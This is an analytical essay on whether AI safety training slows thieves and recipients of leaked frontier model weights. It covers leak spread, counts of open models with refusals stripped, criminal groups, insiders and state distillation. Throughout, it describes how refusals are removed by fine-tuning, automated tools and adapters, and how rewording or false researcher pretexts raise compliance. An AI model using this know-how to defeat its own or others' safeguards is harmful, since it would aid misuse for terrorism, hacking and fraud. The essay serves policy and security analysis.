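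The team had previously hacked Apple, Google and Microsoft Teams, so its success doesn't show that an amateur could do it. It also reached people's accounts and connected apps, which could help an intruder get closer to the weights but isn't the same as copying them. Still, if AI can cut the time an intrusion takes from months to days, groups with small budgets become more plausible thieves. Removing refusals would be a noticeable expense for those groups, so safety training would slow more of the people who steal weights. This effect could be temporary, since AI might also reduce the skill needed for retraining.

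### How many thefts are public?

Few confirmed thefts of model weights are public, Reuters reported in early October 2026 (Alexandra Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). OpenAI and Anthropic have more often reported that Chinese companies extract their models' abilities by using the models' answers to train other models. Extraction produces new weights, with whatever refusals the new developer decides to include. The company doesn't get the original weights, so it has no original refusals to remove.

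In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights. He also asked how the companies protect the weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

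Alper quotes a written warning from Khanna that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. Refusals are more relevant to the first danger, because a rival country could gain a great deal from ordinary programming and research that the model never refuses.

Senators had sent similar questions to nine companies in April, with answers due by 20 May. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the letters asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights and how that number had changed. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they also asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for notifying the government of security threats.

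Congress may soon be better able to get answers. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are harder for companies to ignore than letters from minority members. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised to investigate technology companies, including AI developers.

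The short public record of weight thefts is weak evidence that they are rare. RAND reports that most advanced intruders remain undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Posting stolen weights online reveals the theft, but a state that uses them quietly may go unnoticed. Unreported thefts are therefore more likely to involve states, which have the largest budgets and can most easily afford to remove refusals.

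## Does safety training slow people who receive a leaked copy?

If a thief posts stolen weights online, people who could never have broken into the developer's systems can download them. The least skilled of these people can follow installation instructions and type a question, but they have never trained a model. Safety training should slow them more than any other holder, as long as they can find only copies that refuse.

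### The case for friction

Removing refusals takes little effort for someone who knows how. A beginner with a leaked frontier model would have to find a method that works on an unfamiliar design, collect examples, rent a lot of hardware and notice if the process damaged the model. Many would never start, and some would give up after the model's first refusal.

A beginner can still reword the request. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports how well this works for someone planning terrorism. Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, put requests covering 26 kinds of misuse to 27 models, most of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Lying about the purpose helped, but most attempts still failed. Two of the models had already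 lost their safety training, so the rates for the other 25 must be a little lower.

The test allowed one attempt per request, but someone with their own copy can keep trying without a provider banning them. If each attempt had an independent 42% chance of working, at least one of three would succeed 80% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. Some frontier models, such as Astra, may be harder to persuade.

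Refusals might do the most good with people who have not yet made up their minds. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, quotes Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre, who says that some models with their refusals removed respond enthusiastically to a plan to build a bomb. He worries about the effect on someone who is otherwise alone. Hadley also thinks that encouragement over a long conversation can matter more than any single answer. A leaked copy that still refused would be less likely to give that encouragement. But neither has figures on how many people drop a plan after a refusal, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

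### One skilled recipient is enough

The usual reply is that most recipients don't need to remove the refusals themselves, because one of them can do it and publish the modified copy for the rest to download.

Suppose 10,000 people receive the leaked model and each has a 0.1% chance of having the skill to remove its safety training. The expected number who can do it is 10. If those chances are independent, the probability that nobody can do it is 0.999^10,000, which is about 0.005%, or one in 22,000.

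To produce a public copy, a skilled recipient also needs machines that can handle the model and a reason to share the result. The table shows what happens as the proportion of recipients who meet all these conditions falls.

| Share able and willing to publish | Expected number among 10,000 | Chance that nobody publishes | Recipients needed for a 95% chance that someone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.005% | About 3,000 |
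| 0.01% | 1 | 37% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% | About 300,000 |

If nine out of ten skilled recipients keep their work to themselves, the chance that nobody releases a copy stripped of its safety training rises from almost zero to more than a third. The argument is therefore very strong for a widely shared model that many people can run, and much weaker for one that few people can run or would dare to publish.

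The calculation also assumes that the 0.1% figure is right. People who get a file from the same forum tend to resemble one another. If there were a 20% chance that the leak reached only complete beginners, the chance that nobody could remove the safety training would be at least 20%, however many people received the file.

### What happened to open models

People strip refusals from open-weight models and share the results in large numbers. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models that people had altered to remove safeguards.

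Other counts differ, mostly because researchers include different models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, inferred whether a model had safeguards from the models and data used to make it, and their total includes base models that never had safety training. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for labels that suggest a model is uncensored, but some of these refer only to role-play and don't prove that anyone removed a refusal. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, separates original stripped models from compressed copies of them.

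| Source | Date or period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | 11,598 | Models judged to lack safeguards, including base models and compressed copies |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories with labels that suggest weakened safeguards |
| Casper | November 2025 | About 7,000 | Models found by searching for common labels |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Stripped models and their compressed versions |
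| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 | Models with refusals edited out of the weights |

The best evidence of growth comes from within single sources, such as the tenfold rise WYSU reports. These counts can't be read as a trend across rows.

The figures from 10a Labs fit the republication argument best. At least 1,055 accounts had published a model stripped of its refusals, and 61% had published only one. Three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the people who stripped models also repackaged them. Someone who strips a model therefore doesn't have to make it easy to use, because strangers often do that without being asked.

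Removing refusals also takes less skill than it used to. Before November 2025, according to 10a Labs, it required a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then a free tool automated the process, and the number of new models with refusals removed rose from about 89 a month to about 338. For models that such tools support, the share of recipients who could remove refusals may now be well above 0.1%.

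An altered copy downloaded from the internet usually refuses much less than the original, though it may not comply with everything. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models, which complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unaltered ones. Lin and colleagues tested 84 altered models and found 69% compliance, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. The two models in Hadley's test that had their safeguards stripped complied with 89% and 100% of requests. An unskilled recipient has to rely on copies that others have altered, and may not be able to tell a good one from a poor one.

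Download counts are only a rough measure of how many people use these models, because one person can download a model many times. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of altered models, and models from five accounts made up 60.6% of them. By comparison, a single unaltered Alibaba model had 38.4 million downloads.

There is less evidence on how soon a stripped version appears. A post on the company blog Engenious says that another team stripped a 27-billion-weight Alibaba model within two days in August 2026, and that this usually takes less than a week. Hadley writes that large open models have lost their guardrails within days of release, but he doesn't date individual cases. Writers are more likely to mention fast cases, so the typical delay is probably longer than these examples suggest. Still, a recipient who can't strip a popular, moderately sized model himself might have to wait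 only a few days.

### What carries over to a leaked model

The methods for removing refusals would also apply to a leaked model, and people who already know them could use them. The model's size would not necessarily prevent this. Hadley cites an experiment that removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, though he cautions that editing a model of that scale can harm its performance.

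People who strip safety training from open models mostly work on small ones. About 41% of the models and copies that 10a Labs counted have between three and eight billion weights. Sokhansanj found that the most common size was about eight billion weights, and the most common file size was 15.8 gigabytes. A stolen model that took up 1,000 gigabytes would be more than 60 times as large. Its first recipients might also lack the setup files and compatible software that come with an open release, and automated tools may not work without them.

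Leaked models also differ from open ones legally. Licences usually let people modify open models, and many who do so work in public. The busiest accounts in 10a Labs' count include a student and a three-person conversion service. They would take a much greater risk by publishing a file that the FBI and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars were looking for. The share of skilled people willing to publish would therefore probably be lower than for open models, and that share has a large effect on the calculation.

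A host such as Hugging Face would also have good reason to remove a stolen copy. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face acted on altered models mainly after users reported them, and the owner of stolen weights would presumably report them at once. Removal can work well when copies are concentrated in a few places. One account made 936 (11%) of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, and its profile and models later disappeared from the site.

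10a Labs argues that such removals barely reduce availability because other accounts and sites hold copies. It infers this from the general pattern of copying and doesn't report how many of the 936 were still available elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other hosting sites, which makes complete removal unlikely for many models, but the other two-thirds weren't on any of those sites.

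Removing a leaked frontier model from the main sites would mostly stop casual recipients. People could still pass the file to one another directly, but Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes between many people, any of them can add harmful behaviour, including a backdoor. An unskilled recipient of a stripped, stolen model would have no official version to check it against.

### Which models do low-skilled misusers choose?

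A leaked copy matters less to unskilled misusers if they normally use something else. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they use both commercial services and open models with their safety training removed, and that they choose largely by convenience and the risk of being caught.

Terrorism cases are the hardest to sort by whether people used commercial chatbots or stripped models. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, involving at least 11 different tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't say how many of the tools were of each kind. WYSU reports that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence, and that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used a stripped model to research explosives. It is hard to know which kind of use is more common because nobody can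 monitor a model running on a private computer.

Hadley argues that stripped models suit terrorists well because terrorists have tended to favour tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. This is persuasive for a small model that runs on a laptop. A stolen frontier model that needs a rack of servers is neither cheap nor simple, so by the same reasoning most terrorists would ignore it.

People who make sexual images of children seem to prefer open models, for their privacy as well as their lack of refusals. Casper cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, that offenders choose open image models because they run offline, where no company can inspect the results. Someone who had to rent servers to run a leaked language model would lose much of that privacy.

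Beginners in cybercrime often get help from more experienced people. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about models without safeguards on three underground forums. Twenty promoted ready-made applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build private substitutes for criminal chatbots, and some shared the code. They also found 52 websites that ran models without safeguards for their users, mostly for erotic role-play, though ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 71% of the sites also offered models with safeguards or closed commercial models, so their customers could switch from a model that answered everything to one that was better at the task.

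Ease of use seems to matter more to these users than the supply of stripped models. 10a Labs counted 1,643 public applications built on these models or recommending them, including bots on messaging services that people can use without installing a model. New applications appeared at about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth picked up in mid-2025, months before the automated removal tool came out and around the time a popular registry made the models easier to install. This timing suggests that ease of use mattered more than supply, but doesn't prove it. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the applications and did not have people check its work.

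The alternatives also limit how much a beginner loses when a leaked copy refuses. He could use a stripped open model instead and give up some ability. Open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but in hacking he might give up a lot. Hadley reports that British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, through a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American systems reached 28.5. Kimi K3's own guardrails didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits, so someone who wanted only that level of help would not need a stolen model, or even a stripped one.

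### When the friction survives

Private circulation can keep a copy stripped of its safety training away from unskilled recipients. If a thief shares the weights with 20 people and 0.1% of such people could and would strip and publish them, the chance that at least one does so is 2%. But a thief may well choose capable recipients. If one in ten of them could and would do it, the chance rises to 88%. Private groups also leak, and each new recipient may bring in others.

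When a model is too large for most recipients to run, fewer people can remove its refusals. But safety training doesn't slow recipients who lack the hardware, since they can't use the model anyway. It slows only those who can run the model but can't remove the refusals or find a copy without them. For a frontier model, that group may be small, since people with access to suitable servers often know how to train models or can hire someone who does.

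Hadley calls a model's size a "logistics barrier", and anyone who runs the model as a service could remove that barrier for everyone else. Such services already exist for open models. 10a Labs describes one company that commissioned a stripped model and sells access to it for $0.20 per million word fragments of input. These services may be uncommon, since Sokhansanj found only one stripped model among 529 on a large marketplace for AI models in October 2025. A service built on stolen weights would also need servers and paying customers, which would give investigators something to trace.

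Safety training can also keep slowing most recipients if nobody who removes it wants to publish the resulting model. A skilled recipient may fear prosecution or want to keep an advantage over others. If he wants money, he has a reason not to give the model away, but he can still sell access to it, and his customers then have to pay but don't have to remove the safety training themselves.

Someone who does want to publish may not need to upload the whole model. If he removed the refusals with an adapter, he could share only the adapter with people who already have the leaked weights. For a model with a trillion weights, an adapter 0.2% of that size would take up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Recipients would still need software that can apply the adapter and machines that can run the model.

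Safety training keeps slowing recipients only while these conditions hold. If there were a 5% chance each month that someone published a copy with the safety training removed, the chance that none had appeared would be 54% after one year and 29% after two.

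## Does it slow criminal groups and insiders?

People who download a leaked model usually want to run it, but a thief may only want to sell it or demand money to keep it private. Safety training doesn't slow that kind of thief, and it adds little work for an insider who helped build the model. It is most likely to slow criminal and terrorist groups that are good at breaking in, have nobody who can retrain a model, and want help that the model refuses to give.

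RAND puts all these thieves in one tier, OC3, along with industrial spies. It based the tier's score for each attack method on whichever member would be best at it. A high score therefore means someone in the tier could plausibly use the method to steal weights, but not that every criminal gang could. The scores don't cover what happens after the theft, when the members' skills and aims differ even more.

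| Aim | Likely thief | Does the thief have to remove refusals? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Criminal group | No | Thefts of other companies' models and code |
| Resale | Criminal group or insider | No, but the buyer may have to | The same thefts |
| Ordinary commercial use | Industrial spy or insider | Rarely | Inferred from a theft of design documents |
| Fraud | Criminal group | For some tasks | Inferred from criminals' use of other models |
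| Intrusion | Criminal group | Often, depending on the model | Inferred from criminals' use of other models |
| Weapons | Terrorist group | Usually | Inferred from tests of other models |

No public case shows any of these groups running a stolen frontier model.

### Thieves who never run the model

Thieves can use stolen AI models for extortion without running them. After an attack on the drug company Novo Nordisk in June 2026, an extortion group called FulcrumSec claimed to have taken about 1.3 terabytes of data, including private AI models, and demanded $25 million, SecurityWeek reported. The group listed a 16.7-gigabyte model checkpoint and logs from 113 training runs among the stolen data, according to Security Affairs' *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data*.

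Novo Nordisk refused to pay. According to Claims Journal's *Hacking Group Claims Major Hack of Novo Nordisk And Attempted Extortion* (2026), FulcrumSec then told Reuters that it was exploring private sales but would rather publish the data to discourage other companies from refusing to pay. The group later claimed to have had "a good deal of interest" from Chinese buyers, but it released what it said were 30 models and 70 datasets for free. Paubox, which covers healthcare security, notes that Novo Nordisk confirmed that data was stolen but did not confirm the group's account of how it got in.

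These were research models for developing drugs, so they presumably had no refusals to remove. The case is evidence of what thieves want, and this group could make its threat whether or not the models worked. A group that stole a chatbot could do the same. Refusals would weaken its threat only if the owner expected them to remain after the weights were published, and the reported costs of removing refusals give the owner little reason to expect that.

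A criminal group called TeamPCP also offered to sell about five gigabytes of internal code from the French AI developer Mistral for $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral said the attackers had not reached its core code. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* adds that the sellers wanted a single buyer and threatened to publish everything within a week if they didn't find one. Nobody had independently verified their claims.

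The sale was not reported to include weights, but the sellers said the code covered training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Someone who stole a developer's weights and code like this would have some of the software needed to retrain them.

Thieves may also be getting more places to sell what they steal. The security company Sophos reports that in March 2026 a criminal group announced a platform for exchanging stolen corporate data.

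Someone who sells the weights leaves any work of removing refusals to the buyer, who can ask for a lower price. Suppose removal costs $2,900, the earlier estimate for 40 attempts on a model with two trillion weights. A skilled buyer should then want a discount of about that much on a copy that refuses. That is 12% of the price TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code, but about 0.01% of the ransom FulcrumSec demanded. A buyer without the skill would want a larger discount or might not buy at all, so the best customers for stolen weights are probably those whom refusals slow least.

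### Insiders who know the model

Some employees retrain the developer's models as part of their job. RAND lists research on trained models, including fine-tuning, among the five settings in which a company has to protect its weights. An employee who does this work knows the model's design, has used the software that trains it, and can recognise when retraining has damaged it. He might need a few days to remove the model's refusals, or no time if he can copy a version that was never trained to refuse.

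Insiders have less money than the outside groups in the tier, so a researcher acting alone would probably find it harder to pay for the machines to run a frontier model than to remove its refusals.

A technical job at an AI company doesn't give someone access to all its secrets. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room that he allegedly had no authority to enter. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The complaint doesn't explain what the alleged recordings were for.

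In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account over about a year. The secrets concerned the chips and software Google uses to train and run large models. The department doesn't mention weights. Ding was also founding an AI company in China and told potential investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

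Someone who stole a model's weights for a business like Ding's, or an industrial spy who stole them for a competitor, might never need to remove the model's refusals. Most commercial work, such as writing software or answering customers' questions, doesn't involve requests that a model is trained to refuse. A company selling a chatbot might want to keep the refusals.

The legal risk is also much larger than the cost of removing refusals. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that a judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The restitution alone is about 65 times the $2,900 estimate for removing refusals. An engineer willing to risk prison is unlikely to give up because of a few days' work on the model.

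### Insiders without machine-learning skill

Other insiders can reach the weights but have never trained a model. A systems administrator may have permission to copy files, and a data-centre technician may be able to remove a storage drive. Once they have the weights, they face the same problem as an unskilled person who downloads a leak. They may be even worse off if nobody else has the model, because nobody will have posted a copy with the refusals removed.

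Safety training could therefore greatly slow such an insider if he acted alone and wanted to use the model himself for something it refuses. That combination is probably uncommon, since an employee doesn't need the model to comply if he wants to sell the weights for money or publish them over a grievance.

The technician may also be working for someone else. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribing employees, extorting them and placing a candidate in a job at the company. If a criminal group recruits a technician in one of these ways, the relevant skill at retraining models is the group's rather than the technician's.

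### Groups that can break in but can't retrain

RAND ranks these groups by their skill at breaking in, which is a different skill from retraining a language model. Evidence from criminal forums suggests that many hackers have never learned to retrain one. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that forum members of all skill levels wanted to run their own models to avoid monitoring and account bans, but the advice they exchanged was basic, such as writing prompts in English. They mentioned retraining with low-rank adapters, a method that takes relatively little computing power and is used in many removal experiments, but Check Point Research calls this "aspirational rather than operational". A seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive".

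Forum members estimated that a private, unrestricted model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to 12 months to train. A well-funded group could afford that, since it is 0.5% to 5% of the largest OC3 budget. The time is a bigger obstacle, because a year could be longer than the theft took.

These estimates are for building a useful private system, not for removing refusals alone. Volkov needed only 45 minutes to remove refusals from a model with 70 billion weights. The difference probably comes partly from the forum members' larger goal and partly from their inexperience. More money would help with their inexperience only if they could use it to find someone who knew what to do.

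A stolen frontier model with an unpublished design would be harder to work with than the open models these people discuss, and the thieves could not easily ask strangers for help without revealing what they had. A group like this could plausibly lose months, or give up on using the model itself.

Safety training may slow terrorist groups even more than criminal groups. A criminal group can offer an engineer a share of the profits, while a terrorist group has to find someone who knows how to retrain a very large model and who supports its cause, or will at least work for it. Fewer people probably meet those conditions, but this is an inference. RAND includes well-resourced terrorist organisations in the tier but doesn't assess their skill with AI models, and there is little public evidence on it.

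Forum posts may understate the abilities of the most capable criminals. Check Point Research warns that more capable criminals leave far fewer traces on forums, and a group able to steal weights from a frontier developer would probably be among them. Flashpoint, another security company, believes that criminals had become much more skilled by the first half of 2026. It says that ready-made AI tools for cybercrime are widely available and that criminals can run customised models on their own machines.

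Both companies could be right, because installing a packaged model takes much less skill than retraining an unfamiliar one. Flashpoint's claim is better evidence that criminals could use a stolen model after someone else had removed its refusals than that they could remove the refusals themselves.

### Hiring someone or buying a service

Criminal groups often work with others who have skills they lack. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a group that steals passwords and access keys and works with ransomware and extortion operators to make money from its break-ins. Thieves with model weights could similarly look for an engineer to remove the safety training. 10a Labs found a company that had commissioned an open model without refusals, which is some evidence that people will do this work for others.

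A criminal group that tries to hire an engineer to work on stolen weights risks being reported, because the engineer would probably realise that the model had never been released and might contact the police or its owner. Suppose each engineer the group approaches has a 5% chance of accepting and a 2% chance of reporting it, and the group keeps asking until one of these happens. It would find an engineer 71% of the time and be reported 29% of the time. If the two chances were swapped, it would be reported 71% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that having to hire someone can expose even a well-funded group.

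A group that bribed a researcher to steal the weights might avoid this search, because the researcher could also remove the refusals or choose a copy without them.

Buying a ready-made criminal AI service wouldn't remove the refusals from a stolen model, because customers get answers from a model the seller already has access to. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that most of these services rely on commercial models, often with jailbreak prompts, or on adapted open models. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a market dominated by sellers of jailbreaks, with few independent models. Google found that one service advertised as an independent model actually ran on jailbroken commercial ones.

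These services can still give a group less reason to steal a model. In a 2025 article by Greig, Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace said jailbreak services would let criminals use such tools without the skill to develop them. Rapid7 reports that basic memberships start at a few dozen dollars, while professional systems can cost thousands. But many services are short-lived, and some are scams.

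In these accounts, some people who run local models offer to produce forbidden answers for others, which is the closest thing to a service that removes safety training. Check Point Research saw early signs of this practice but doubts it will last, because earlier criminal AI services mostly failed to deliver what they promised.

### Getting help from other AI systems

A group could also use another AI model to help with the retraining, which would be cheaper than hiring an engineer and wouldn't require trusting anyone new. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, FulcrumSec claimed that it used a team of AI agents to analyse the private models it took from Novo Nordisk. FulcrumSec did not claim to have retrained them, but the case shows how criminals might use AI to understand models they didn't build.

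The best evidence that AI can replace a team of engineers comes from malware development. Check Point Research describes a developer who used a commercial coding assistant to produce more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. The company estimates that the work would have taken three teams 30 weeks. But the developer already knew a lot about security and could judge the results. Hackers who had never trained a model would be less able to spot bad advice about retraining one.

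Removing refusals is a smaller job than writing that malware, though, and researchers have published methods for it. The group could easily check whether the refusals were gone by asking the model questions it used to refuse, but checking whether it had kept its other abilities would be harder. For competent programmers, AI assistance could plausibly cut months of work to weeks. That makes AI assistance a stronger objection than the services now on sale to the claim that safety training slows these groups, although there is no public case of criminals using it to retrain a stolen frontier model.

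### Fraud, intrusion and weapons

A group's need to remove refusals also depends on what it wants the model to do. Much of the work in fraud looks harmless. Rapid7 lists translating messages from victims and processing stolen data among criminals' uses of AI, along with more obviously criminal work such as drafting phishing messages and forging documents. A request to translate a letter may contain no sign that the letter is part of a fraud. Cheaper models can do much of this work too, so a fraud group has little reason to steal a frontier model.

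Groups that break into computer systems have more to gain. Check Point Research cites a test in which leading commercial models consistently produced exploit code that compiled, at about three cents per software flaw. The results from locally run models were "often broken". A stolen frontier model could give hackers the quality of a commercial model without the risk of losing their accounts.

Hackers can already get a lot of help from commercial models. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The security company ReliaQuest reports that most people on the forums it reviewed prefer to misuse existing models because this is cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own. Groups able to steal weights may make the same choice.

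Refusals of hacking requests also vary widely between models. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b didn't refuse hacking tasks, while Astra refused most cyber jailbreaks. A group that stole a model like Astra would therefore have much more reason to remove its refusals.

Models probably refuse requests for help with weapons most consistently. In Hadley's terrorism tests, models refused most requests about explosives but complied with most requests about planning. The hacking results came from different models and tests, so a precise comparison isn't possible. Still, Hadley's results suggest that a terrorist group could get some planning help from a stolen model without modifying it, but would more often need to remove refusals to get help with a weapon.

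## Does it slow state programs?

Removing safety training would probably take a leading state's existing engineers days or weeks. A state with capable spies but few AI engineers could need months. RAND's two highest tiers of attackers include both kinds of state because RAND ranks attackers by their skill at espionage, and budgets in both tiers far exceed the cost of removal. Both kinds of state would also face bigger obstacles, such as a shortage of chips, and most of these obstacles would exist even if the stolen model had no safety training.

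### China's model builders

China is the clearest public example of a rival state with people who train very large models. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, nearly seven times as many as the largest Llama model that Dombrowski and colleagues retrained. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

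Moonshot credits its own engineering for Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, the head of its enterprise business, said that a new training method learned as much from 20 trillion word fragments of text as older methods do from 40 trillion (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The model also sends each fragment through only 16 of its 896 specialised parts. The efficiency figure is the company's own, but anyone can download the finished model, and a team that built it could very probably retrain a stolen model of similar size.

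There is also public evidence that Chinese military researchers can adapt a foreign model themselves. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including researchers from the army's Academy of Military Science had retrained an early Llama model to answer military questions. Meta said its terms prohibited this use. The model had only 13 billion weights, so the case is better evidence of interest and basic skill than of the ability to work with a frontier model.

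### Copying a model through its answers

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying the abilities of American models through distillation (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The agencies allege that the companies collected billions of word fragments this way from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier.

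The alleged targets included reasoning, mathematics, software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.AI allegedly used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' step-by-step reasoning. The companies allegedly used resellers to hide their locations and pools of premium accounts to get around usage limits.

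Anthropic had already made a similar accusation against Alibaba. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

None of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment on the advisory, according to Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. Seven weeks earlier, Moonshot had denied distilling K3, and Huang had attributed its performance to the company's own design work. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many companies, including American ones, use distillation, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said the allegations had no legal basis, the state newspaper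 Global Times reported (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

In an earlier statement about K3, the ministry had also denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, while calling distillation widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Both claims could be true if Chinese developers mostly distil their own models, which is a common way to make smaller, cheaper versions.

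Outsiders can't tell how much the companies copied. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when the White House first made the accusation about K3, some researchers objected that it had offered no evidence. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, The Insider reports. Training on Claude's answers would explain that, but so might training on the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online.

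The advisory also has a problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1 came out, so DeepSeek can't have used it to train that version, though it could have used it for later versions of V3.

Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody knows how much of K3's ability comes from distillation, but Moonshot has more than enough skill to remove refusals either way. If the agencies are right, these companies have plenty of practice at collecting examples and retraining large models on them, which is what a holder does to remove refusals. If Moonshot is right, its engineers can also design a near-frontier model without copying.

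Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals with 51 examples. If we assume each example was 500 word fragments long, they total about 25,500 fragments. One billion fragments is roughly 39,000 times as many.

A company's skill is still not automatically available to the state. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, but being aware of it is much less than directing it. Any estimate of how quickly Chinese intelligence could get Moonshot's or DeepSeek's engineers to work on stolen weights would be a guess.

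### Why distillation is an alternative to theft

Someone who copies a model by distillation doesn't take the original weights and can choose what the new model refuses. Alibaba allegedly used fake accounts and innocuous-looking conversations, which Osmonbekov (2026) contrasts with stealing servers or smuggling chips.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that distillation could remove guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Those guardrails concern political slant more than dangerous requests, but someone who copies a model this way can leave out either kind.

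A state that wants its own models to be better at programming or mathematics can therefore get part of the way by distillation, without breaking into anything. But the copier has to pay for training, and the copy is usually weaker than the original. The copy also learns only from questions that the original will answer. If Astra refuses to write an attack or a classifier blocks the reply, the copier gets nothing useful to train on.

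Classifiers and refusals help protect a model's hacking and weapons knowledge from distillation. They don't limit a state that steals the weights for long, because the classifiers are separate from the weights and the state can remove the refusals. These safeguards therefore give a state a reason to steal the weights, and that reason is stronger if it wants those abilities than if it just wants the best general model it can get.

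### Which state uses would meet refusals?

Most of what a state might do with a stolen model looks like a customer's ordinary work. The table lists likely uses. The judgements about intelligence analysis and routine government work are inferences, because no public case shows a state running a stolen frontier model.

| Use | Would refusals get in the way? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software, translation and logistics | Rarely | The requests resemble those of ordinary customers |
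| AI research and training better models | Rarely | Most of this work is programming and mathematics |
| Writing training examples for the state's own models | Rarely, except on dangerous subjects | Chinese companies allegedly obtained billions of fragments from models that still had their safeguards |
| Intelligence analysis | Sometimes | It depends on whether the request reveals a harmful purpose |
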